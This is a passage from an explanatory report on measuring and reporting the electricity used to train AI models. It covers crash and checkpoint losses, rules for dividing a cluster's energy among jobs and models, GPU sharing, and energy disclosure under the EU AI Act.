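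When saving a checkpoint takes 18 seconds and failures are 56.2 hours apart on average, saving about every 45 minutes wastes the least time. The actual interval was 134 minutes for most of the training. The interval that wastes the least energy would be even shorter than 45 minutes, because GPUs draw far less power while saving than while repeating steps.

Downtime after a crash probably took more hours than the repeated steps but used less energy. Lablup reports a median downtime of 1.9 hours when software restarted the job and 3.3 hours when people did. If each of the 23 endings had caused that much downtime, the nodes would have been down for 44 to 76 hours, or 3% to 6% of training time. If the nodes drew a quarter of their working power while down, the downtime would add about 1% to the energy, compared with 1.7% for the repeated steps.

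Failed restarts can also add hours to a log when no training took place. Lablup studied 12 series of automatic retries, totaling 73 attempts, in which the software tried again about every 11 minutes. Only a third of the series ended with a working job.

These losses grow with the size of the cluster. *PHOENIX* cites a report that training on about 100,000 GPUs fails roughly every 18 minutes, and that each recovery stalls the whole job for about ten minutes. Erben and colleagues, whom Lablup cites, estimated a failure every 30 minutes at that scale. With the figures in *PHOENIX*, GPUs would spend 36% of the time stalled. If they drew a quarter of their working power during stalls, the stalls would account for about 12% of the computing energy, so a GPU-hour log would greatly overstate the electricity used during stalls.

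In the same report, checkpoints are 100 steps apart and each step takes about 20 seconds, so the job saves about every 33 minutes. That is longer than the average time between failures, so most attempts would crash before saving anything. A cluster that large needs some way to replace failed machines without restarting the whole job from its last checkpoint.

Hardware that slows down is harder to spot than hardware that fails, because there may be no error message. A slow GPU delays every other GPU in the job. Lablup cites Lin and colleagues, who found that slow workers affected 42.5% of jobs on production clusters and wasted 10.4% of GPU-hours, mostly because of uneven workloads and software pauses rather than faulty machines. The other GPUs draw less power while they wait, so a slow worker increases logged GPU-hours by a larger proportion than energy use.

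### Failed jobs on a shared cluster

Over about four months in 2022, about half of the energy used by Lisa, a Dutch national cluster with 338 nodes, went to jobs that ended unsuccessfully because of errors, time limits, lack of memory or broken nodes. Chu, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found this in *Generic and ML Workloads in an HPC Datacenter* by matching job records with power readings taken every 30 seconds.

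That half covers both machine learning and ordinary scientific computing. Machine-learning jobs made up 9% of submissions and used 39% of the energy. Of these jobs, 63% finished normally, 17% failed and people cancelled 13%.

Not all of that half was wasted. Jobs that reached their time limit took more than a quarter of the running time and an even larger share of the energy. Many training programs save checkpoints and continue in a new job, so a timeout can be a routine break in a run that eventually succeeds. Outright failures tended to use little energy, since about 85% of the machine-learning jobs that failed did so within six minutes.

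Lisa also differs greatly from a modern training cluster. Nearly all of its machine-learning jobs used a single node, with graphics cards from 2017 and 2018. The result is therefore better evidence about ordinary research computing, where people experiment and make mistakes, than about a closely supervised pretraining run. It still suggests that a project's energy total should include jobs the scheduler marked as unsuccessful, at least until someone has checked what they produced.

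### Dummy work that keeps power steady

Some of the electricity on the meter goes to calculations run only to keep the power draw steady. During training, thousands of GPUs compute together, pause to exchange results and then compute again. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while exchanging data. The change takes milliseconds and recurs every few seconds. Checkpoints and crashes cause longer drops. Generators can't adjust within milliseconds, and the swings can damage equipment on the grid.

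One remedy is to keep the GPUs busy with dummy work during the pauses. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this on a cluster of 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs. A small program runs continuously on every GPU and issues calculations whose results are thrown away. It backs off when it detects that it is competing with the training job. The program can draw nearly 800 W per GPU and slows training by less than 3%.

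Dummy work uses energy, and both meters and GPU sensors record it. A GPU-hour log reflects it only as a slightly longer run, and an estimate based on the amount of calculation in training would omit it.

The extra energy depends on how long the pauses last. If they take up a tenth of the time in the 50,000-GPU example, average power would be 32.2 MW without smoothing. Dummy work that held power at 35 MW throughout would add 2.8 MW, or almost 9%, which comes to about 2 GWh over a 30-day run.

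Dummy work also makes some of the other evidence harder to interpret. If it ran during a checkpoint, the drop from 600 W to 100 W would mostly disappear. A stalled GPU would count as active under Lei and colleagues' definition, because its computing units would be above 5%. Developers who run such a program should therefore say so, and ideally measure its power separately.

Batteries and capacitors can smooth power with much less waste. EasyRider is a prototype that places a battery and an electrical filter between each rack and the building's supply. The battery charges when the GPUs pause and discharges when they resume. This loses a little energy each time, but an upstream meter would read close to what the rack used. NVIDIA's GB300 racks contain capacitors for the same purpose, but these cover swings of only about 60 milliseconds. For longer swings, the system still relies partly on dummy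 work.

### Reconciling a meter with a log

Suppose a developer reserves 1,024 H100s for 30 days, or 737,280 GPU-hours. Of these, 600,000 are productive, 60,000 go to repeating steps after crashes, and the GPUs are idle for the remaining 77,280. Each GPU, together with its share of the server and other computing equipment, draws 1.05 kW when active and 0.25 kW when idle. The building has a PUE of 1.2.

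The building's meter would show about 855 MWh for the reservation. Someone working from the log might multiply the productive hours by the chip's rated 700 W and report 420 MWh. The difference between the two breaks down like this:

| Component | Calculation | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Productive hours at the chip's rated power | 600,000 × 0.70 kW | 420 MWh |
| Servers and other computing equipment in those hours | 600,000 × 0.35 kW | 210 MWh |
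| Repeated steps | 60,000 × 1.05 kW | 63 MWh |
| Idle hours | 77,280 × 0.25 kW | 19 MWh |
| Cooling, power conversion and other building loads | 20% of 712 MWh | 142 MWh |
| Building meter | | 855 MWh |

The meter reading is about twice the log-based figure, though neither is wrong. A meter on the racks would read 712 MWh because it would exclude the energy used by the building. (The rows add up to 854 because of rounding.)

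Most of the gap comes from equipment that the log-based figure doesn't include. Repeated and idle hours account for 82 MWh, or 99 MWh with their share of the building's load, which is less than a quarter of the gap. A developer who counted every hour but still multiplied by 700 W would get 516 MWh, well below the meter reading.

In this example, there are fewer repeated hours than idle ones, but the repeated hours use more than three times as much energy. A developer who can investigate only one kind of lost time should probably choose the repeated hours.

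The assumed wattages are plausible for H100 servers, if slightly high. In the two large language-model jobs that Newkirk and colleagues examined, each GPU and its share of the server averaged about 0.97 kW. The idle server drew 0.23 kW per GPU. Using 0.97 kW for active GPUs lowers the meter reading in the example from 855 MWh to about 790 MWh. The difference could represent switches and storage, which the example includes in its 1.05 kW.

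On a real cluster, the calculated total rarely matches the meter reading this closely. If the meter reads higher, the first thing to check is whether it also covers someone else's nodes. Another common cause is jobs missing from the list, especially short runs that crashed.

The instruments may also be wrong. Ardestani and colleagues found that the power supplies in Meta's racks consistently overstated the racks' power draw, compared with an oscilloscope and sensors on the panels feeding the racks. PUE can also change during a run. The company hosting Morrison and colleagues' Texas cluster told them its PUE varies between 1.1 and 1.2 depending on how busy the cluster is. In the example, using 1.1 would lower the total by 71 MWh, nearly as much as removing all the repeated and idle hours from the computing total.

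### When the meter reads lower

A meter can show less energy than an estimate from GPU-hours when GPUs spend much of their reservation idle. Suppose a storage fault had stopped the same 1,024 GPUs for most of the month, leaving them active for 250,000 GPU-hours and idle for the other 487,280. The computing equipment would use 384 MWh and the whole building 461 MWh. Multiplying all the allocated hours by 700 W gives 516 MWh, so the building's meter would show 11% less than the estimate, even though it also covers servers and cooling.

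With these assumptions, the meter reading for each allocated GPU-hour is:

Energy per allocated GPU-hour = 1.2 × (0.25 + 0.80 × share of hours active) kWh

This equals 0.70 kWh when GPUs are active for about 42% of their allocated hours. Below that share, the building's meter reads lower than the estimate from rated power. For a meter on the racks, the threshold is 56%. Switching off the idle nodes would lower the reading much further, to about 315 MWh if one ignores the switches and storage that have to stay on.

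The meter can also read lower than the estimate on a busy cluster if the estimate uses a high enough power rating. The Brookhaven server is rated at 10.2 kW, or about 1.28 kW per GPU. Multiplying that by all the GPU-hours allocated in the well-run month gives 940 MWh for the computing equipment, while the rack meter recorded 712 MWh. Similarly, Meta limited its GB200s to 1,020 W, so an estimate based on their 1,200 W rating would overstate GPU energy by at least 18%.

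For the university cluster that Lei and colleagues measured, an estimate based on the GPUs' rated power would probably exceed the energy used by the whole cluster, including cooling and other overhead. The GPUs used 74 MWh, compared with 179 MWh at full rated power. Lei and colleagues cite an estimate that GPUs account for about 60% of the power in such servers, which would put the servers' total at about 124 MWh. A PUE of 1.2 would raise that to 149 MWh, still below the 179 MWh. The true gap may be smaller, because GPUs account for less of a server's power when they are idle, and the 179 MWh includes hours when no job had reserved the GPUs.

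## Energy per model when many models share a cluster or a job

When a cluster trains several models, its meter gives only the total energy used, so reporting a figure for each model requires a rule for dividing that total. Two reasonable rules applied to the same total can give figures for one model that differ by a factor of two.

### One cluster, two jobs

Suppose a cluster has ten eight-GPU servers that draw 2 kW each when idle. For 100 hours, model A trains on four of them, which draw 8 kW each. Model B trains on another four, but its GPUs often wait for data, so those servers draw only 4 kW each. The last two servers sit idle. The meter records 5,200 kWh, of which A's servers used 3,200, B's used 1,600 and the idle pair used 400.

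| Allocation rule | Model A | Model B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By GPU-hours | 2,600 kWh | 2,600 kWh | 5,200 kWh |
| By active energy | 3,900 kWh | 1,300 kWh | 5,200 kWh |
| Idle energy by reservation, active energy by use | 3,400 kWh | 1,800 kWh | 5,200 kWh |

Each job used 3,200 GPU-hours, so the GPU-hour rule splits the total in half. Active energy is what the servers use above their idle level. Ten idle servers would have used 2,000 kWh in 100 hours. A added 2,400 kWh to that and B added 800 kWh, so the active-energy rule assigns A three-quarters of the total. The last rule divides the 2,000 kWh of idle energy equally, because A and B reserved the same number of servers, and adds each job's active energy to its share.

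Dividing by GPU-hours requires only the scheduler's records, but it assigns B some of the electricity that A's servers used. Dividing by active energy assigns A three-quarters of the idle energy, although B kept just as many servers switched on. The mixed rule avoids both problems and is probably the best of the three for a cluster with power readings for each server. Under this rule, if A had also reserved the two idle servers as spares, it would be assigned 60% of the idle energy, and the totals would be 3,600 kWh for A and 1,600 kWh for B.

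When every job has its own GPUs, a cluster can attribute most of the energy directly to the job that used it. *GREEN* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler that calculates each job's power every 30 seconds by adding the readings from its GPU sensors, an estimate for the CPUs based on how busy they are, and a fixed amount for memory and other parts. The cluster then needs an allocation rule only for the remaining energy, such as that used by idle servers and network switches, so the choice of rule matters less.

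### How Google divides idle and active power

Google uses a more detailed version of the mixed rule to divide its data centres' electricity among its products. Schneider and Mattia (2024), in *Carbon accounting in the Cloud*, explain the method. Google samples each machine's power every five minutes and averages the readings over an hour. It then separates idle power from "dynamic power", which is everything above the idle level, and allocates them as follows:

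1. If one team controls a machine, that team gets its idle power.
2. If several teams share machines, they divide the idle power in proportion to the capacity each has reserved in the cluster.
3. Whoever used a machine during the hour gets its dynamic power, in proportion to their use of its processors.

Reserved capacity includes memory and disks as well as processors, so Google converts them to a common scale based on the power they draw when busy. One processor core counts the same as about 20 GB of memory, 1 TB of solid-state storage or 6 TB of hard disk.

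Schneider and Mattia give the example of a 16 MW cluster with two users. One has reserved all the capacity for high-priority work, and the other runs low-priority jobs on whatever is free. The machines draw 6 MW when idle, 14 MW during the day and 12 MW at night. The high-priority user does 75% of the work by day and 50% at night.

| Method | High-priority user, day | Low-priority user, day | High-priority user, night | Low-priority user, night |
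|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's method | 12 MW | 2 MW | 9 MW | 3 MW |
| By share of work only | 10.5 MW | 3.5 MW | 6 MW | 6 MW |

At night the low-priority user does half the work but is assigned only a quarter of the power. Google reasons that users who reserve capacity should be assigned the idle power, because it installs machines to meet their demand. That is fair as long as low-priority work uses capacity that would otherwise sit idle, but less fair if the operator starts buying machines to keep up with that work.

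The method is less helpful for dividing energy among AI models. Nearly all of Google's machine-learning machines belong to a single team, which is therefore assigned all of their idle power and usually all of their dynamic power. The team has a sound total but still has to divide it among the models it trained. Using the third step for that would be a mistake on GPU servers, because the GPUs draw most of the power and CPU use is a poor guide to how much they draw. Schneider and Mattia acknowledge that the step could work badly on machine-learning hardware.

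Google's method also covers storage and other internal services. Google divides about two-thirds of these services' energy using records of which teams used their processors and disks, and the rest in proportion to teams' internal payments. For example, a team that pays $1,000 of a storage service's $10,000 daily revenue is assigned 10% of that service's energy. Google then adds the building's overhead in proportion to each team's energy.

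### Marginal energy

A job's marginal energy is the extra energy the cluster uses because the job runs. In the ten-server example, leaving out B would have saved 800 kWh if its servers had stayed on, or 1,600 kWh if the operator had switched them off. Leaving out A would have saved 2,400 or 3,200 kWh. In either case, the marginal energies of A and B add up to less than the 5,200 kWh on the meter.

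Marginal energy is the right number for deciding whether to run another job, but a report that uses it needs a separate line for energy not assigned to any job. This unassigned energy can be large when jobs share a server. In *EaCO*, Haghshenas and Hashemi (2024) trained standard image classifiers separately and together on servers with eight V100 GPUs. AlexNet used 24.7 kWh alone, ResNet-50 used 47.9 kWh alone, and the two together used 50.9 kWh. Adding AlexNet to a server already training ResNet-50 therefore took only 3.1 kWh, while adding ResNet-50 to a server already training AlexNet took 26.2 kWh. These marginal figures add up to 29.3 kWh, which leaves 21.7 kWh unassigned.

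The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, solves this by averaging a job's marginal energy over every order in which the jobs could have arrived. AlexNet adds 24.7 kWh if it comes first and 3.1 kWh if it comes second, so its share is 13.9 kWh. ResNet-50's share is 37.0 kWh, which brings the total to 50.9 kWh. Dividing that total equally would give each model about 25.5 kWh, slightly more than AlexNet used when running alone on the server.

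*FaasMeter* (2024), a paper on measuring the energy of small programs that share cloud servers, treats the Shapley value as the best standard for dividing energy. Calculating it exactly requires measuring the energy of every combination of jobs, which takes 3 measurements for two jobs and 1,023 for ten. For AI models, each measurement would be a complete training run, so nobody is likely to do this for more than a few small models.

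*FaasMeter* therefore applies the principle only to shared energy and divides idle power equally among the programs. Equal shares make sense for many small programs, but on a training cluster they would assign a one-GPU experiment as much idle energy as a thousand-GPU run. The paper recommends that developers trying to make a program more efficient look at its individual energy, without any share of idle power, and that providers setting prices use the full amount.

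### Several jobs on one GPU

Jobs can also share a single GPU, and then even the GPU's own power sensor gives only a combined reading. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides a GPU into up to seven isolated parts. Monitoring software can report how busy each part is, but not how much power each part draws.

Vamja, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances*, tried to calculate the missing figures for an A100, which draws about 85 W when idle. They divide idle power among the parts in use in proportion to their size. If one job has two-sevenths of the GPU, another has three-sevenths and the rest is unused, they assign 34 W to the first job and 51 W to the second.

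The power above idle is harder to divide, because two jobs running together can draw less than the sum of what each would draw alone. In one test, two language models answered queries on separate parts of the GPU. The power predictions for the two parts added up to much more than the sensor reading, with an average error of about 40%. Vamja and colleagues then scaled the predictions to match the measured total.

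Scaling guarantees the right total but not the right split. To check the split, they changed the load on one part of the GPU and watched whether the other part's figure moved. It moved when they used a general power model of the whole GPU, but hardly moved when they built a power model during the run from readings for each part. The second result is encouraging, but no instrument can confirm the split, so any energy figure for an AI model trained on part of a GPU is an estimate.

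### One launch for many models

So far each model has had its own job. A developer who wants many small models can instead train them in one shared job, which the scheduler treats as a single program on a single set of GPUs. The energy can be compared with a simple formula:

Separate jobs = N × (F + m)

One shared job = F + N × m × c

N is the number of models. F is the fixed energy each launch uses for tasks such as starting the program and loading data, and m is the energy used to train one model. The factor c is the effect of sharing. It is below 1 if the models fill GPU capacity that would otherwise sit idle, and above 1 if they slow each other down.

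Suppose F is 3 kWh, m is 5 kWh and c is 1. A model trained separately takes 8 kWh, while 100 models trained in a shared job take 503 kWh, or 5.03 kWh each. The saving comes entirely from launching one job instead of 100.

The shared job uses less energy as long as:

c < 1 + F × (N − 1) ÷ (N × m)

In this example the limit is about 1.59, so the models could slow each other down considerably before sharing wasted energy. If the launch took only 0.05 kWh, the limit would be 1.01. Large training runs are closer to the second case because they last for weeks and the launch uses a tiny part of their energy.

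The formula leaves out the energy GPUs use while waiting for other models in the same job. A job usually keeps all its GPUs until the slowest model finishes. Suppose each of the 100 models trains on its own GPU, which draws 0.5 kW, and 99 of them finish in ten hours while one takes twenty. The 99 idle GPUs draw 0.1 kW each for the last ten hours, which adds 99 kWh, and the slow model uses an extra 5 kWh. Together these raise the average from 5.03 to 6.07 kWh per model. Releasing each GPU when its model finishes would avoid the 99 kWh.

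In a shared job, one model's crash can also stop all the others. Suppose each model has a 1% chance of crashing its job halfway through, and the jobs save no checkpoints. With separate jobs, the expected loss across all 100 models is 5.5 kWh. A shared job has a 63% chance of crashing, and each crash wastes about 253 kWh, so the expected loss is about 160 kWh even if the second attempt always succeeds. This raises the average to about 6.6 kWh per model, which is still below 8, and regular checkpoints would reduce it.

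How far a crash spreads depends on how the models share the GPU. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run on a GPU at once. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (Schieffer, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a serious fault in one of these programs stops all the others. MIG isolates the programs from one another.

### How much energy GPU sharing saves

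The largest measured savings come from models too small to keep a GPU busy. Voigtländer, Giffels and colleagues (2025), in *Pinpoint resource allocation for GPU batch applications*, repeatedly trained a small neural network for particle physics on a server with eight A100s. They recorded the power of the whole server and tried five set-ups:

| Set-up | Trainings at once | Average run time | Server power | Energy per training |
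|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training per GPU | 8 | 10.6 minutes | 748 W | 59.25 kJ |
| CPUs only | 64 | 82.1 minutes | 665 W | 51.95 kJ |
| Simple sharing, with programs taking turns | 96 | 41.4 minutes | 1,203 W | 31.15 kJ |
| MPS | 96 | 16.2 minutes | 1,396 W | 14.17 kJ |
| MIG | 56 | 9.4 minutes | 1,328 W | 13.39 kJ |

The server drew nearly twice as much power with MPS or MIG as with one training run per GPU, but each run used less than a quarter of the energy. Running one per GPU, the default on many clusters, used more energy than training on the CPUs alone.

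The difference between MPS and MIG is too small to rank them, because the instruments were accurate only to about 5%. The figures are also based on a server that is always full. After the team introduced MPS on part of its cluster, which has older V100S GPUs, each GPU ran four or five jobs at peak times, compared with twelve in the test, so the savings in daily use are probably smaller.

Dividing shared energy by separate energy gives a rough value for c if the comparison includes the fixed energy of each launch. The value is 0.53 for simple sharing, 0.24 for MPS and 0.23 for MIG. The trainings were nearly identical, so dividing the server's energy equally among them was reasonable. Dividing it among a mixture of jobs would be harder, because monitoring software attributes all the work under MPS to a single process.

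Haghshenas and Hashemi tested larger jobs, which took about 35 hours each when run alone:

| Models | Trained separately | Trained together | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet and ResNet-50 | 72.6 kWh | 50.9 kWh | 30% |
| AlexNet and VGG-16 | 80.1 kWh | 55.0 kWh | 31% |
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | 89.1 kWh | 60.8 kWh | 32% |
| AlexNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | 106.3 kWh | 59.0 kWh | 44% |
| AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | 113.8 kWh | 65.6 kWh | 42% |
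| All four | 161.7 kWh | 93.7 kWh | 42% |

Adding another model saved less energy as the GPUs filled up. ResNet-18 added 10.6 kWh when it joined AlexNet and VGG-16, less than a third of the 33.7 kWh it used alone. ResNet-50, the fourth model, added 28.1 kWh, or 59% of what it used alone.

Sharing also delayed the results. The average job took 44.2 hours when all four models ran together, about 24% longer than when they ran separately. (The paper reports a 19% increase, which doesn't match its tables.) Dividing the energy of the four-model run by its average power gives a duration of about 48 hours, so the slowest model probably ran about four hours longer than the average.

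These jobs left a lot of GPU capacity for sharing. AlexNet kept the GPUs busy only 5% of the time and VGG-16 48%, yet all four models took almost the same time. Something other than the GPUs, perhaps loading images, seems to have limited the speed. The energy figures are partly modelled, because Haghshenas and Hashemi estimated the power of everything except the GPUs from CPU use.

Their most quoted result, a 39% saving across a whole cluster, comes from a simulation. In the larger, 64-node simulated cluster, sharing reduced the number of active nodes by 47%, and much of the saving depends on putting the unused nodes into a low-power state. On a busier 28-node cluster, the method used only 8.3% less energy than an existing scheduler that already made jobs share GPUs when space ran out.

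Sharing can also increase energy use. Schieffer and colleagues ran seven copies of various programs on one H100, first one after another and then all at once. Sharing reduced GPU energy by 26% on average, and by 37% with MIG, the best method. But in one of their two tests of training GPT-2, a small language model, sharing used more energy than running the copies in turn, so c was above 1.

A single GPT-2 training run drew 500 to 650 W, most of the GPU's 700 W limit. Seven copies running together repeatedly hit the limit, and the GPU slowed its clock to stay within it. Dividing the H100 into seven parts also left 15% of its computing units unusable. Both effects probably contributed, though the study didn't measure how much each one added.

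The study counted only GPU power. Sharing let the programs finish sooner on average, so including the rest of the server would probably make the average saving larger.

Results for other training jobs are also mixed. *Energy Efficient Scheduling of AI/ML Workloads on Multi Instance GPUs* (Lipe, Karia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which MIG made some fine-tuning jobs up to 55% faster with 42% less energy, while small image models took about 10% longer per training example. The paper's own scheduler scored 68% better than leaving the GPU undivided, but that score combines energy with missed deadlines, so the 68% is not an energy saving.

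### Fused models and shared adapters

Instead of running separate programs side by side, developers can combine several models into one program. *Horizontally Fused Training Array* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) does this for models with the same structure, such as the near-copies trained in a search for good settings. Because these models perform the same operations on arrays of the same shape, the software can combine each set of matching operations into one larger operation. This gives the GPU more to do at once without changing the mathematics.

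A related method trains many adapters on one base model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model to a new task while the original weights stay frozen. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). *LoRAFusion* (2025) gives the example of an adapter that adds only 0.29% more parameters to a 70-billion-parameter model. Developers usually train each adapter in a separate job, even when the base model is the same.

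*ALTO* (2026) explains that one pass through the frozen base model can serve several adapters. Each adapter's training examples still have to go through the base, so the shared pass handles more examples at once. Training ten adapters together therefore doesn't cut the computation to a tenth. The saving comes from loading one copy of the base and keeping the GPUs busier. *LoRAFusion* attributes most of the benefit to less time lost in coordinating GPUs.

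Published results for fused models and adapters are mostly about speed. *PLoRA* (2025) reports up to 12.8 times the throughput of separate training, and up to a 7.5-fold reduction in the time needed to train a whole set of adapters. The second figure is the better guide to energy because it includes time when some of the GPUs are idle after finishing their work.

Converting the time saving into an energy saving requires knowing how power changes. The H100 server at Brookhaven drew 1.9 kW when idle and 8.4 kW in a stress test, so busier GPUs could raise such a server's power by a factor of 4.5 at most. In *PLoRA*'s best case, the energy for the set would therefore fall by at least 40%, or by 87% if power stayed the same. The true saving is probably between these figures, but only a measurement could narrow the range.

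Joint training of adapters is still fairly new in practice. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes reinforcement learning software that includes it as an experimental feature. A single batch can mix examples from several adapters, so neither GPU-hours nor power readings can separate their energy use. It would be sensible to divide the energy among adapters in proportion to the tokens processed for each, since most of the work is passing tokens through the base model.

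### One base model for several released models

Sharing can also be part of the training plan. The Allen Institute for AI trained one base model for each size of Olmo 3 and then made a Think and an Instruct version from it. In the formula, the base is F and the extra training for each version is m. For the 32-billion-parameter models, the base took 1,515 MWh of facility energy, according to Morrison and colleagues, and the extra training took 98 MWh for Think and 6 MWh for Instruct. There are at least three ways to count the base:

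| Treatment of the base | Think | Instruct | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted in full for each model | 1,613 MWh | 1,520 MWh | 3,133 MWh |
| Divided equally | 856 MWh | 763 MWh | 1,619 MWh |
| Listed separately | 98 MWh | 6 MWh | 104 MWh, plus 1,515 MWh for the base |

Counting the base in full gives the energy needed to make that model from scratch. But the figures for two models that share a base shouldn't be added together, because the sum counts the base twice and is nearly double the electricity used.

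Equal shares add up correctly, but they change whenever someone makes another version. If the institute released a third model from the same base, the share for each would fall from 757 to 505 MWh, even though the first two had not changed. Outside developers can also build on an open model, so nobody knows how many versions there are. Listing the base separately avoids both problems and lets readers do either of the other calculations themselves.

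The same approach suits small adapters. Each developer could report the adapter's own energy and name the base model. If 1,000 people each trained an adapter on the 32-billion-parameter base and counted all the energy used to train the base, their figures would add up to about 1.5 terawatt-hours, roughly a thousand times the energy actually used.

Sharing a base model saves energy, but how much depends on what developers would have done otherwise. Training each of the four Olmo 3 models from scratch would have taken about 3,777 MWh in total instead of 1,947, so by that comparison sharing saved 48%. Few developers would have repeated months of pretraining to make a second version, though, so the 48% is more a measure of the double counting that results from including the shared stages in every model's total than of electricity saved.

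### One network cut into many sizes

A developer who wants models of several sizes can train one large network and cut smaller ones from it. Training sometimes uses the whole network and sometimes only part of it, so that the parts can also work on their own. Cutting out a smaller model afterwards takes hardly any electricity.

Suppose training three models separately would take 100 MWh for the large one, 50 MWh for the medium one and 25 MWh for the small one, or 175 MWh in total. Training a shared network that provides all three takes 130 MWh, which is more than the large model alone because the smaller sizes also need training. Sharing saves 45 MWh if all three models are needed, but if only the small one is needed, training it separately uses less energy.

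Dividing the 130 MWh equally gives 43 MWh per model, which is more than the small model would have used if trained alone. Dividing it in proportion to what each model would have used alone gives 74, 37 and 19 MWh. That seems fairer, but it relies on estimates for training runs that never took place.

The number of models in such a network is also unclear. If it has ten layers and each can have one of three widths, there are 59,049 combinations. Dividing 130 MWh by that number gives 2.2 kWh per model. Almost none of those models would be used, so a developer should divide only by the number of sizes that people wanted.

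### Dividing by the number of models

Any per-model average can make a large project look small, because the developer chooses what counts as a model. In the earlier example, training 100 models took 503 kWh, or 5.03 kWh each. Training 10,000 would take about 50,000 kWh, about 100 times as much, but the average would fall slightly to 5.00 kWh.

Averages also hide differences between models. Dividing the energy of Olmo 3's final runs equally among the four released models gives 487 MWh each, but training from scratch would take 320 MWh for the smaller Instruct model and 1,613 MWh for the larger Think model.

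The number of models can mean the number a developer started, finished or released. If 80 of the 100 models in the shared job finished training and the developer released only the best one, the job's 503 kWh works out to 5.03 kWh per model started, 6.3 kWh per model finished or 503 kWh per model released. The last figure suits the released model best, because the other 99 were development runs.

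## What disclosure rules ask for and what a full report states

The European Union requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document how much energy the models use, but not to publish the figure. The United States is planning a yearly survey of electricity use by data centres, not by models. Neither has defined what counts as training energy, so developers who want others to be able to interpret their figures have to disclose more than the rules require.

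### The energy rules in the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Its Annex XI lists what a "provider", the company or organisation that puts a model on the European market, must document about a general-purpose model, which is one that can do many kinds of tasks. The list includes the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". Providers that don't know the consumption may base the figure on the computing resources they used. Providers can therefore use either a meter reading or a GPU-hour estimate, and the annex doesn't specify a unit, a method or the equipment to count.

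The Act's preamble also encourages people to develop AI in an environmentally friendly way. The Green Software Foundation, an industry body that promotes lower-carbon software, points out that this guidance is not binding.

Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, give more specific instructions. They led the group that drafted the transparency chapter of this voluntary code, which providers can follow to help show that they comply with the Act. The chapter includes a form with these fields on energy and computing:

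| Field | What the AI Office can see | What national authorities can see |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used for training | Megawatt-hours, measured or estimated, to at least two significant figures | The same |
| Method for the energy figure | A description of about 100 words | The same |
| Training time | The period measured, in calendar days and in days of use for each type of chip, to at least one significant figure | The period measured and a range, such as one to three months |
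| Computation used for training | Number of operations, to at least two significant figures | Order of magnitude only |
| Computation used to run the model | Number of operations for a stated test task | The same |

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has to request this information, either for itself or for national authorities. Each request must state its purpose and legal basis, and everyone who receives the answers must protect trade secrets. The public and companies that build products on the model don't get the energy figure. The code encourages providers to consider publishing some of their documentation but doesn't require it.

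Providers may enter "N/A" for training energy if they can't estimate it because they lack critical information from a compute or hardware provider. They should then state what kind of information is missing.

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model must document only its own changes, and names the original model elsewhere on the form. This avoids counting a shared base model's energy twice. Most providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls a systemic risk. The Olmo 3 team would probably have been exempt, yet it published far more about energy than the form requires.

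### What the EU form would reveal

The form has no field for which runs and equipment the energy figure covers. For Olmo 3, a provider could enter 680, 1,400, 1,900, 10,000 or 12,000 MWh, depending on what it counted. The form also has no field for a range, although many estimates are not precise to two significant figures.

The AI Office may still be able to spot a figure that covers only GPUs by comparing it with the training time. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 43,800 GPU-days, which a provider could round to 40,000. If the provider also reported 740 MWh, the energy divided by GPU-hours would be 0.69 to 0.88 kW per GPU, allowing for the rounding. That range includes the H100's rated 0.7 kW and is too low to cover the rest of the server and the building.

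An entry of 1,400 MWh would give 1.3 to 1.7 kW per GPU, so it would have to cover more than the GPUs. But the AI Office couldn't tell from this calculation whether the 1,400 MWh came from a building's meter or from GPU-hours and assumed factors. It would need the provider to describe the method in more detail than "estimated from computing resources".

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, has complained that the "N/A" option violates the Act and makes the disclosure rules unenforceable (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). His objection seems strong, because the Act already allows estimates from computing resources, and a developer that rents GPUs nearly always knows how many hours it paid for. The estimate might be rough, but it would be more informative than "N/A".

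Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to explain the possible mismatch between the code and the AI Act (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). She closed the inquiry in October 2026, but the announcement doesn't suggest that the problem is resolved (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

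The Commission could set a common method through a delegated act, a regulation that fills in the details of an existing law. Providers describe their own methods on the form only because no such act existed when the code came out. The Commission asked AI developers for evidence on energy use in April 2026, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the intended results are a measurement framework for the Act and possibly an energy and emissions label for AI. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a common method yet.

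Providers now have more reason to take the documentation seriously. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But because the definition of training energy is unclear, providers can't be sure which figure would satisfy the AI Office.

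The EU is also introducing labels for data centres. Holt (2026), in *The EU will force data centers to disclose their energy and water*, describes a proposed sustainability rating that would come before minimum performance standards. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026) applies to facilities. A rating could therefore help a developer choose a site or check a PUE, but it would not show how much energy any one model used.

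### The proposed US survey of data centres

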